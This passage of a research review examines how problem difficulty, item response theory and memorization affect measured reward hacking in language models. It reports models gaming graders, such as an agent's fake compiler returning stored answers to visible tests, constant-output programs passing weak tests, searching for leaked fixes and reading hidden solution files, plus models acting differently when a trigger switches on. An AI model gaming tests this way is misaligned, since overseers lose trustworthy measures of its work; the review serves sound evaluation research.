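Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models with the same tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for hacking on the ordinary problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than Claude on the ambiguous ones. Ranking the models on either group of problems would have been a poor way to predict their ranking on the other, whereas in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* the ranking at one difficulty level did help predict the ranking at the other.

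Hacking declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, although the ten models overall showed no clear trend over time. Gabor and colleagues warn that the decline may only mean that these models now hack on harder tasks instead. But the decline also appeared on the ambiguous problems, where greater ability helps less because the tests reject even correct programs. This is some evidence that the models' propensity to hack really fell, although nine problems are too few to be sure.

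### Comparisons between different tasks

The remaining studies compare tasks that differ in much more than difficulty. Gui gave eight models 20 repair tasks from three large software projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Each model attempted each task three times. The environment was sealed, so Gui counted attempts to find the fix, such as searching the project's history or the rest of the disk for a later version of the code.

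Gui reports that more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. No model tried to cheat on two small tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to a description of an image format. Two of the eight models tried to cheat when changing the path setting for a code-formatting tool, and seven did when fixing LLVM's debugging output.

Gui's measure of difficulty is debatable, however. It is the standard deviation of the reward (the score for a run) across repeated attempts at a task. This is high when models solve the task on only some attempts and low when they always solve it or always fail, so a hopeless task can look as easy as a trivial one. The measure works as a scale of difficulty only if none of the 20 tasks is close to hopeless.

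The tasks also differ in size and type. Correcting an email address takes little exploration, while a difficult compiler bug can take a long search, which gives the model more chances to look somewhere it shouldn't. One FFmpeg task involved the build system, and all eight models were flagged for inspecting installed packages. Gui considers this ordinary engineering, since the task called for it.

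Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a separate baseline, was not flagged for anything else on any of the 20 tasks. It tried to cheat on 15 of 23 Cybench puzzles when Kouremetis and colleagues gave it web access and did not forbid cheating. Not every model looks for the answer when a task is hard, and a model's behavior on one kind of task may be a poor predictor of its behavior on another.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of task sizes. Coding agents had to build 30 complete programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while held-out tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, one visible test might group records and another might join two tables, but a held-out test would do both in one query.

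The researchers call the difference between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests the reward hacking gap. A program that passes 100 percent of the visible tests and 35 percent of the held-out tests has a gap of 65 points. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, so their visible scores barely differed.

The gap grew with program size, measured by the length of a reference solution. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

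Most of this gap does not come from reward hacking, in the sense of exploiting the grader. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed in combination. The researchers say of one such database that the agent was not deliberately hacking. Larger programs have more features that must work together, so the gap would grow with size even if every agent were honest. The gap measures how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, which is useful to know but is not a hacking rate.

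One deliberate exploit shows how difficulty can favor a hack. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. The agent first built a real one that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out tests. It later produced a fake compiler that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The fake passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the fake. If the real compiler had passed every visible test, the fake could not have scored higher.

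An earlier study by the same researchers, reprinted in the paper's appendix, looked at what happens as honest improvements run out. Agents repeatedly revised small programs for graphics processors to make them faster. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better public score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement in a full workload. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The researchers infer that most of the genuine gains came early. However, they count any change that helps only on the public test as hacking, including honest optimizations that turn out to be useless in practice.

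Shetty and Jain (2025) audited GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software. To succeed, a model must keep the program correct and achieve at least 95 percent of a human expert's speedup. A detector based on GPT-5 compared each solution with the expert's, judged several times whether it was a hack, and took the majority verdict. On average, the detector classified 30 percent of solutions as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18 percent of all attempts, and up to 30 percent of attempts by reasoning models such as o3.

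These rates are far above those on EvilGenie's ordinary problems. GSO's tasks are demanding, but the audit has no easier tasks for comparison. Speed is also easier to fake than correctness in some ways, for example by storing results from earlier calls or removing features that take time. The audit shows that hacking can be common on difficult tasks that have an honest solution, but not how much of the hacking is due to difficulty.

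METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports the largest contrast. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

Difficulty is only one of METR's three explanations. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The two benchmarks may also have used different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. A fair test of difficulty would hide the scoring function in both benchmarks or show it in both.

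### A case where harder problems drew fewer hacks

*Countdown-Code* found the opposite pattern. The study trained small open models on an arithmetic puzzle that rewarded them for solving it or for tampering with the files that defined and checked it. The models first learned from about 15,600 example solutions, roughly 1.2 percent of which contained hacks. Reinforcement learning then made the hacking much more common.

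The researchers next tested three of these models on ordinary programming problems. HumanEval consists of short Python functions, and the LeetCode problems need more complex algorithms. The models could see up to three tests for each problem. A language-model monitor looked for programs that copied the answers to those tests or returned a fixed value in order to pass them. These are the hacking rates among solutions that passed the visible tests:

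| Model after training | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

All three models' rates were two fifths to three quarters lower on the harder benchmark. This is more surprising because the rate counts only passing solutions, which would normally raise it on harder problems.

The paper's explanation is that hacks are harder to carry out successfully on more difficult problems. This is plausible for some hacks. One HumanEval problem asked for the largest divisor of a given number that is smaller than the number itself. Both visible tests used prime numbers, for which the answer is 1, so a model passed them with a program that always returned 1. A constant is less likely to pass three tests when the answers are long or varied.

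The argument is less convincing for a program that simply lists the visible inputs and their answers, because the model can copy both without understanding the problem. Harder problems sometimes have longer inputs, which would make copying more error-prone, but a model should usually still be able to do it.

The two benchmarks also differ in style, the kinds of answer they require and how they present the tests, any of which could affect hacking or the monitor's judgment. The monitor's agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. These models had also been through training that rewarded hacking, which may have led them to hack even on problems they could have solved. *Countdown-Code* is good evidence that a harder benchmark does not always yield a higher measured hacking rate, but weak evidence that difficulty itself reduces hacking.

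### Whether hacking could rise and then fall

The conflicting results could be different parts of a single curve. As problems get harder, the model has more reason to hack, but the hack may also get harder. The rate of successful hacks would then rise at first and fall once few attempts succeed, which is the floor effect.

Suppose a model attempts a hack in 20 percent of the runs where honest work would fail and never hacks otherwise. The other numbers in this example are also invented:

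| Difficulty | Honest solve rate | Share of attempted hacks that work | Attempted hacks, all runs | Successful hacks, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 19.0% | 1.9% |

The rate of successful hacks would rise from 0.9 to 6.0 percent and then drop to 1.9, while the rate of attempted hacks would rise throughout. The model is equally willing to hack when stuck at all three difficulty levels. Attempts could also fall if a harder task leaves the model no time to look for an exploit, or if the model gives up on exploits that seem unlikely to work.

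Whether a harder task is also harder to hack depends on the exploit. Copying an answer from an exposed file is about equally easy for any problem, but writing a fake that passes a test gets harder as the test gets stricter. On GSO, Shetty and Jain found that fewer hacks passed as the required speedup increased. A stricter threshold changes which hacks succeed, so the falling rate doesn't show that models became less willing to attempt them.

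Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the exploit while keeping the Wordle game the same. They tested six levels of difficulty, with 30 runs per model at each level. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the location of the solution file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and the key was in another folder. The hacking rate fell steadily as the file became harder to reach.

Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location and never read it at any other level. At the other levels, they may have failed to find the file or may not have looked for it. They may also have taken the stated location as permission to read the file, in which case their 100 percent rate at the easiest level is weak evidence of cheating.

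Finding an exploit can also take time. In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. They often needed several games before their first hack. An evaluation that stops after one game would miss hacking by a model that cheats once it finds a way but needs more than one game to find it.

In these experiments, hacking increased as the puzzle got harder and decreased as the exploit got harder. Roth and colleagues did not raise both difficulties together, so they did not test whether hacking would then rise and fall.

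The other studies show only parts of such a curve. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has two difficulty levels, which are too few to show a peak. Its rates level off or dip slightly in chains of six and seven steps, but each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single hack changes a model's rate by 20 percentage points. *Countdown-Code* could have shown the falling side of the curve, but it compares only two benchmarks, and they differ in more than difficulty.

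SpecBench has a floor effect in individual runs. On the compiler task, where the median gap was 55 points, some agents' compilers did not work at all. They failed both the visible and the held-out tests, so their gap was zero, the same as a perfect compiler's. The average gap across the benchmark still grew with program size, so the floor effect did not reverse the overall trend.

None of these studies shows hacking rise and then fall with difficulty in a single experiment. The controlled comparisons mostly show hacking increasing with difficulty, over a range where the exploits still worked. A convincing test of the full curve would need at least three difficulty levels for the same task and separate counts of attempted and successful hacks, because only the successful ones need to fall at the hard end.

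## Item response theory and how much a problem reveals about hacking

Most of the controlled experiments found more hacking on harder problems, so two benchmarks of the same size can reveal very different amounts about a model's propensity to hack. Researchers can calculate the difference with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits. An IRT model uses a test taker's ability and an item's difficulty to predict whether the test taker will pass the item. In AI research, the test takers are language models and the items are benchmark problems.

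### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability P that a test taker passes an item:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 0.5. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes difficulty. If a model's ability is 3 units above an item's difficulty, the model passes 82 percent of the time when a is 0.5, 95 percent when a is 1, and 99.8 percent when a is 2.

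Researchers estimate these numbers together from a table of which models passed which items. Only the gap between θ and b affects the prediction, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) related the scale to human working time. They fitted the model to results from several benchmarks, including 170 tasks for which METR had recorded or estimated how long a skilled person takes. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that time (R² = 0.81), and a task one unit harder took people about 2.26 times as long.

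### What a result reveals about ability

Item information measures how much one result narrows down an estimate. For ability, it is

a²P(1 − P)

An item adds little information when its result is nearly certain in advance. With discrimination a equal to 1, an item provides 0.25 units of information if the model has a 50 percent chance of passing it, 0.0475 at 95 percent, and 0.0099 at 99 percent. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires 16 items that the model passes 50 percent of the time, 85 that it passes 95 percent of the time, or 405 that it passes 99 percent of the time.

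The difficulty of an item that every model passes also cannot be estimated, because any sufficiently low number fits and the estimate runs toward minus infinity. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, none of which measures reward hacking. They describe the study as the largest psychometric analysis of safety benchmarks so far. They removed unanswered items and items on which all models got the same result, which left 5,067 of the original 5,255.

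Items that every model fails, like items that every model passes, don't help distinguish between models' abilities. For this reason, Liu and colleagues kept only the Cybench tasks that at least one model had solved. This makes sense for estimating ability or difficulty, but doing the same when evaluating hacking would discard the tasks on which a model has the most to gain by cheating.

### What a run reveals about hacking

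The extension to hacking that follows is this reference's own derivation, not a published result. It starts from the assumption that a model hacks only when its honest attempt would fail. A run then contains a hack with probability (1 − s)p, where s is the honest solve rate and p is the conditional hacking rate. Let p depend on a propensity parameter φ (phi) through a logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−φ))

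A model with φ = 0 hacks in half of the runs where it is stuck, and one with φ = −1.39 hacks in a fifth of them.

For any yes-or-no outcome with probability q, the information about φ is the square of the rate at which q changes with φ, divided by q(1 − q). Here q is (1 − s)p. The logistic curve has slope p(1 − p), so q changes at the rate (1 − s)p(1 − p). Putting these into the definition and canceling gives

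information per run = (1 − s)p(1 − p)² / (1 − (1 − s)p)

The table shows the result for p = 0.2. The last column is the number of runs needed for a standard error of 0.5 in φ, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for p of about 9 to 40 percent.

| Honest solve rate (s) | Hacks expected in 1,000 runs | Information per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.0065 | 619 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 0.027 | 150 |
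| 0.50 | 100 | 0.071 | 57 |
| 0 | 200 | 0.16 | 25 |

A run on an almost-solved problem carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as a run on a problem the model cannot solve. In every row, the evaluator would expect to see five or six hacks by the time the estimate is that precise. What matters is mostly the number of hacks, and on easy problems they take a very long time to collect. (With so few hacks the standard errors are only approximate, but the comparison between rows holds up well enough.)

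Knowing exactly which runs got stuck would raise the information at s = 0.95 only from 0.0065 to 0.008, because just one run in twenty gets stuck.

As problems get easier, they become uninformative about hacking sooner than about ability. At a solve rate of 95 percent, an item still provides 19 percent of its maximum information about ability, but only 4 percent of the information about hacking that an unsolvable item would provide. A benchmark can therefore still rank models by ability when it has almost stopped measuring their propensity to hack. The two purposes conflict for the hardest problems, because a problem that the model always fails provides the most information about its hacking and none about its ability.

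In a mixed benchmark, a few hard problems can supply most of the information about φ. If a model solves each of 90 problems 95 percent of the time and can never solve another ten, those ten supply 73 percent of the information, but the headline hacking rate still averages over all 100.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula treats s as known, but a count of hacks determines only the product (1 − s)p. A hacking rate of 1 percent fits a model with s = 0.95 and p = 0.2 as well as one with s = 0.98 and p = 0.5. The evaluator therefore has to estimate s another way, for instance from runs with the exploit closed. The formula also assumes that the evaluator detects every hack and that runs are independent. If a model keeps using the same loophole once it has found it, ten hacks are weaker evidence than ten independent hacks would be.

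Easy problems measure p even less well if the model also hacks in runs it could have passed honestly. If it hacks in 2 percent of those runs, the information about φ at s = 0.95 falls from 0.0065 to 0.0023, even if the evaluator knows the 2 percent rate exactly.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that p is the same on every problem. If p is 0.05 on almost-solved problems and 0.2 on unsolvable ones, a run on an unsolvable problem carries about 70 times as much information as a run on an almost-solved one, rather than 25 times. If p is instead higher on the almost-solved problems, they still reveal little, because a run at s = 0.95 never carries more than about 0.0075, whatever the value of p. A run on an unsolvable problem carries more than that unless p is below about 0.8 percent or above 99 percent. A very low p on an unsolvable problem could mean that the model is honest, or that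 it is not capable of the exploit, which is the floor effect.

However, if p varies with difficulty in an unknown way, no single φ describes the model, and a thousand runs on unsolvable problems give a precise estimate for unsolvable problems only. This matters to a company that will use the model for routine work, where the model rarely fails but may behave differently when it does.

Comparing models does not establish the dependence either. Gabor and colleagues plotted hacking rates against accuracy and found that hacking generally fell as the solve rate rose. That pattern would appear if p were constant, but also if p were lower in stronger models.

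### Propensities that easy questions can measure

Some researchers choose easy questions on purpose when they measure propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, studied four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (answering beyond one's knowledge). More ability always helps on a test, but a model can have too much or too little of traits like these. For example, an adviser who takes reckless risks or none at all loses money.

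Their model therefore gives each item a lower and an upper limit and multiplies two logistic curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper. Success is likely when the test taker's propensity lies between the limits. For example, if a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, the test taker can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly.

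If one limit goes to infinity, the two-sided model becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. Reward hacking is a one-sided case, since a model cannot hack too little. This is a reason to think a single logistic curve for p is adequate, but it is not evidence that hacking follows one.

For each propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions that were easy enough for a wrong answer to reflect bias more than inability. They then used system prompts to push twelve models toward one extreme or the other, at seven levels of strength. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the intended and the measured level was at least 0.9, so the easy questions detected changes in the propensity. Exceptions included an Nvidia model whose measured introversion correlated only weakly with the intended level (r = 0.12).

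The measurements also helped somewhat to predict results on six existing benchmarks. The researchers trained a program to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. When the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not been trained on, adding information about propensities raised the AUC by 0.019 on average. On benchmarks it had been trained on, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

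Easy questions work here because every one of them presents the temptation. Each question about pots includes a red pot to tempt a model that prefers red, however good the model is at arithmetic, and harder arithmetic would only add errors unrelated to color. An easy coding problem removes the temptation for a model that hacks only when honest work fails, though easy problems suit hacking that happens even when honest work would succeed.

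*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. The glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and one measures its fragility by varying the force. On the paper's account, a capability varies with the demands of a task, a propensity varies with its incentives, and the two are conceptually independent. In reward hacking, though, making a problem harder changes both demands and incentives, because it requires more of the model and gives it more to gain from a hack. To separate the two, an evaluator also has to vary something else, such as how easy the exploit is to reach.

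A larger set of questions in the same style would not fill the gap. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the two-sided method to 28 propensities and 8,376 items, each meant to respond to only one propensity, but reward hacking is not among the 28. The items are also somewhat imprecise. A language model judged which levels of a propensity would lead to the right answer, and its range matched the intended one exactly in 30.5 percent of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2 percent. One could write a multiple-choice question about what to do when a program keeps failing its tests, but the answer would show what the model chooses when it reads about being stuck, which may differ from what it does after an hour of failed attempts.

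### Estimating the difficulty of coding problems

The information formula requires a solve rate for each problem, but running a model many times on every problem is expensive. IRT can estimate missing solve rates from other models' results. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) went further in *Agent Psychometrics* by predicting the difficulty of coding problems that no model had attempted.

They used SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, GSO and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. They first estimated each problem's difficulty from public results, using a simpler IRT model in which all items discriminate equally. Then they trained a regression to predict that difficulty from the problem statement, the tests, the reference solution and the state of the code repository. Some of the inputs were a language model's ratings of, for example, how much specialist knowledge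 a task requires.

For new problems from SWE-bench Verified, the predictions reached an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.718 from using each agent's average success rate and 0.945 from an IRT model fitted to all the results. Adding the tests, solution and repository to the problem statement improved the predictions, so a problem's description alone is a poor guide to how often a model will fail to solve it.

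Predictions for a new benchmark were weaker. The best AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with about 0.91 for an IRT model with access to the results. Ge and colleagues call these predictions a coarse first estimate. An evaluator could probably use them to recognize that a planned set of problems is much too easy, but not to calculate p from a hacking rate.

Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into a language model part and a scaffold part. The sum of these parts predicted the results of new model-scaffold combinations nearly as well as an IRT model fitted to data from those combinations (an AUC of 0.930 against 0.949 on SWE-bench Verified). In hacking evaluations, s therefore depends partly on the scaffold. A better scaffold can lower the observed hacking rate by helping the model solve more problems, even if the model's tendency to hack has not decreased.

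### Few models and several traits

AI researchers often have only tens or hundreds of models on which to calibrate test items, while exam boards calibrate their questions on thousands of people. To test how much the smaller sample matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured those items' discrimination in the other. On two of the benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, the items kept only 28 and 38 percent of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent.

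Running the same models more often is no substitute for testing more models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated runs of one model reduce the noise in its results but do not add test takers. Related models also tend to fail on the same items, so ten versions from one developer provide less information than ten unrelated models. Hacking experiments use even fewer models, often no more than ten.

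A more basic objection, from Voudouris and colleagues, is that when researchers infer difficulty only from results, a "difficult" item is just one that many of the tested models failed, and its difficulty estimate changes whenever someone adds or removes a model. Two items can also have the same difficulty for different reasons, and the IRT model does not show how to write another item like them. Voudouris and colleagues propose defining difficulty before the test, from features of the task. Human working time is one such measure, and its close match with IRT difficulty in *BRIDGE* makes the objection less worrying for software tasks. Giving each item a single difficulty is still a simplification, since a problem may be easy for one model only because that model saw it in training.

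A single number may also be too few to describe a test taker. Across the eight safety benchmarks, one trait explained 47 percent of the variation in models' scores, while three traits explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models with higher scores on one benchmark tended to have lower scores on another.

Hacking could likewise involve several separate tendencies. Claude Opus 4.8 often tried to look up answers on Cybench, but not in Gui's repair tasks. A model may readily search for a leaked solution but be unwilling to alter a test. A coding run also depends on at least two abilities, solving the problem and finding the exploit, which probably improve together. An evaluator who fits a single hacking propensity to all these results may get a number that describes the benchmark's mix of exploits more than the model.

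### How hacked passes distort the estimates

IRT takes each pass at face value. If every hack succeeds and nobody notices, a model passes with probability s + (1 − s)p. For p = 0.2 and a discrimination of 1, the error looks like this:

| Honest solve rate | Apparent solve rate | How much easier the item looks, in units of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
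| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.2 |

The distortion is largest on the hardest items. If only one model hacks an item, the hack mostly raises that model's estimated ability. If many models hack the same item, its estimated difficulty falls, and an honest model that fails it looks less able than it is. *Position* (2025) explains that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates under IRT if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. A hacked pass therefore raises the estimate more on a highly discriminating item.

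The expression s + (1 − s)p equals p + (1 − p)s, which has the same form as an older extension of IRT. Weak candidates pass some multiple-choice items by luck, so psychometricians add a guessing parameter, the minimum pass rate for someone with no ability. Undetected hacking raises the low end of the curve in the same way. But each item's guessing parameter is the same for every test taker, whereas p differs between models, so adding this parameter would correct for hacking only if all the models hacked equally often.

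Research on leaked exam questions comes closer. The model in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) assumes that a candidate who has seen an item in advance always answers it correctly, and that everyone else follows the ordinary IRT curve. It also assumes that advance knowledge is unrelated to ability. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data* (2019) makes a similar assumption about cheating in general, but acknowledges that weaker candidates are probably more likely to cheat, and includes simulations that violate the assumption. Reward hacking is linked to ability even if p is the same for every model, because weaker models get stuck more often.

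A candidate who has seen a fifth of the questions and a model that hacks a fifth of the time when stuck have the same chance of passing each item. The candidate uses the leak on easy and hard questions alike, while the model cheats only on problems it would have failed. Since their results look the same, we can tell these two kinds of cheating apart only by looking at how the candidate and the model reached their answers.

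An unusual pattern of passes and failures can still raise suspicion. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern is for someone of the estimated ability, as when a candidate fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had instructed to be extra cautious during an evaluation. At a threshold set to flag 10 percent of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90 percent of runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97 percent of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It flagged only 35 percent of runs in which the model was cautious on every item, because the results looked like those of an ordinary model with a different level of the trait being measured.

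They did not test the method on reward hacking, but it seems likely to have the same weakness there. A model that can exploit only a few hard problems would leave an odd pattern in its results, while one that can exploit every problem would look more capable.

Reading the transcripts solves the detection problem, but the evaluator then has to decide how to score the hacks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one example, METR's time horizon, which comes from a logistic curve much like an IRT curve, but with the time humans take on a task in place of its estimated difficulty. METR runs each model six times per task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible hacks, and several reviewers check the flagged runs before METR fits the curve.

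GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as successes. When METR left those runs out instead, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate had no runs left. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

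Each way of scoring hacks depends on an assumption about how the model would have done without hacking. Counting hacks as failures is correct if the model hacks only when it would otherwise fail. The Cybench experiments suggest that this is sometimes far from true, since many models solved puzzles legitimately once they were told to. For those models, counting hacks as failures underestimates ability. Counting hacks as successes assumes that the model could have solved every problem it cheated on. Leaving out runs with hacks assumes that they would have gone about as well as the other runs on the same task. It also removes most data from the hard tasks, where ability and propensity to hack are hardest to estimate.

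## How memorization makes a problem easier for one model

Item response theory normally gives each problem a single difficulty that applies to every model. Memorization breaks this assumption because it makes a problem easier only for models that saw it in training. A model that has memorized a problem gets stuck on it less often, so an evaluator has fewer chances to see whether it would hack.

### How training data makes a problem easier

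A model can memorize a problem most directly when its training data contains the exact problem and its solution. SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, so a model's training data may include the bug report, the fix and the tests. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) lists three less direct routes: a paraphrase of the problem, the document it came from, and later discussion of the benchmark. Paraphrases are especially troublesome for developers cleaning their data, because they still raise scores but a search for overlapping text misses them.

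Practice on close variants helps too. A model that has trained on many problems about the shortest path through a grid will find the next one easier, even if that exact problem is new to it. Most people would call this learning, but there is no sharp line between a close variant and a paraphrase. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) count a problem as seen if the model's training data contains anything the researcher chooses to treat as the same problem.

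Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data. Fu and colleagues looked at the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had a disclosed training set.

### Storing a solution and using it

A model does not memorize all of its training data. In their review of 50 papers, Fu and colleagues report that models usually need repeated exposure to a text before they can reproduce it word for word. Even then, a model may store an answer without using it.

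In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) separately measured how much a model memorized test questions and how much it used that memory. They trained versions of BERT, a small, early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of labeled test questions, such as sentences from film reviews rated by how positive they were. They defined memorization as how much better the model filled in missing labels on those questions than on unseen ones. They defined exploitation as the same difference in performance after they had trained the model for the actual task.

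With 200 copies of each question, memorization reached 60 percent and exploitation almost 40 percent. In another run, with 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was 15 percent but exploitation was below 1 percent. When the questions appeared early in training, exploitation reached 17 percent and exceeded memorization, so a model may benefit from material it cannot recite. These models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were simple classification, so the percentages don't carry over to coding agents, but the distinction between memorization and exploitation does. Asking a model to recite a bug fix shows whether it stored the fix, but only its results on the task show whether it uses it.

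### A fall in difficulty for one model

Let m be the amount by which memory lowers a problem's difficulty for a particular model. The two-parameter model then becomes

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b + m)))

with m = 0 for a model that never saw the problem. Take a discrimination (a) of 1.5, an ability (θ) of 1 and a difficulty (b) of 1. Without memorization, the honest solve rate is 0.50. If m is 2, it is 0.95. Out of 1,000 runs, the number in which honest work fails drops from 500 to about 47. A model that hacks in a fifth of such runs would produce 100 hacks in the first case and about 9 in the second, with no change in its propensity.

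Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing the same item. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket scores may be easier for pupils who follow cricket than for equally able pupils who don't. To test for it, researchers estimate each person's ability from other items and check whether group membership still helps predict the result. With language models, the two groups are models that saw the item in training and models that did not.

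Subtracting m suits partial help, such as familiarity with a project's code. Recall of a complete fix is closer to all or nothing, like knowing the answer to a leaked exam question. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* gives the pass rate on a leaked question as (1 − π)s + π, where s is the pass rate before the leak and π is the share of candidates who know the answer in advance. For a single model, π can be the chance that it recalls the solution in a given run.

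Under this formula, recall reduces failures by the same proportion at every level of difficulty. With π at 0.9, it has about the same effect as m = 2 in the example above. But on a problem with an honest solve rate of 0.05, m = 2 removes only about half of the failures, while recall with π at 0.9 removes nine tenths. Complete recall therefore damages a hacking evaluation more, because it also removes failures on the hardest problems, which normally provide the most evidence about hacking.

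### Leaked exam questions

*Defining Item Compromise* (2006) defines an exam question as compromised if its results have changed, usually because it has become easier, and a leak or overexposure is a reasonable explanation. Wide exposure alone is not enough. This is close to the distinction between a model storing an answer and using it.

A leak leaves traces besides a higher pass rate. In *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016) simulated a leak in real data from a German medical admission test. They picked 92 of the 920 candidates, favoring weaker ones, and changed 90 percent of their answers on 11 reused questions to correct ones. Those questions became easier and discriminated less well between strong and weak candidates. Candidates who got one of them right were more likely to get the others right than their ability predicted, a pattern called local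 dependence. A score combining the three signs identified all 11 questions while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. Detection became unreliable when fewer than 5 percent of candidates had seen the questions.

Other methods look for the people who knew the answers. In *Detecting Test Cheating Using a Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model*, Shu (2010) gave each candidate two abilities, a true ability and a "cheating ability" that includes the benefit of advance knowledge. The model uses the cheating ability for exposed questions answered by candidates it classifies as cheaters, and the true ability otherwise. Earlier work had assumed that a cheater always answers an exposed question correctly, but Shu's model allows for incomplete knowledge.

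Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy*, applied Shu's model to six exams at a Portuguese medical school and estimated that 1.2 to 3.7 percent of students knew questions in advance. The method makes many errors when cheating is rare. In simulations where 5 percent of students had advance knowledge, it flagged about 24 percent.

An evaluator of coding models could use the same idea to estimate how well a model would do without having memorized any of the problems, but would need enough problems that the model had certainly not seen. If a model remembers every problem in the set, its results look like those of a more capable model. These statistics also rely on hundreds of candidates, and hacking studies include only a small number of models.

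### Original and paraphrased questions

When there are too few models to compare with each other, researchers can compare each model with itself. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used results from 47 public models on four benchmarks of science, arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge. Each question came in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that memorized the original should do better on the original.

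Researchers checked the method on 74 versions of Meta's Llama 2 that others had trained on known material. Versions trained on the test questions scored an average of 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after a correction for how much harder the paraphrases were. Versions trained only on the legitimate practice questions had no advantage on the original wording.

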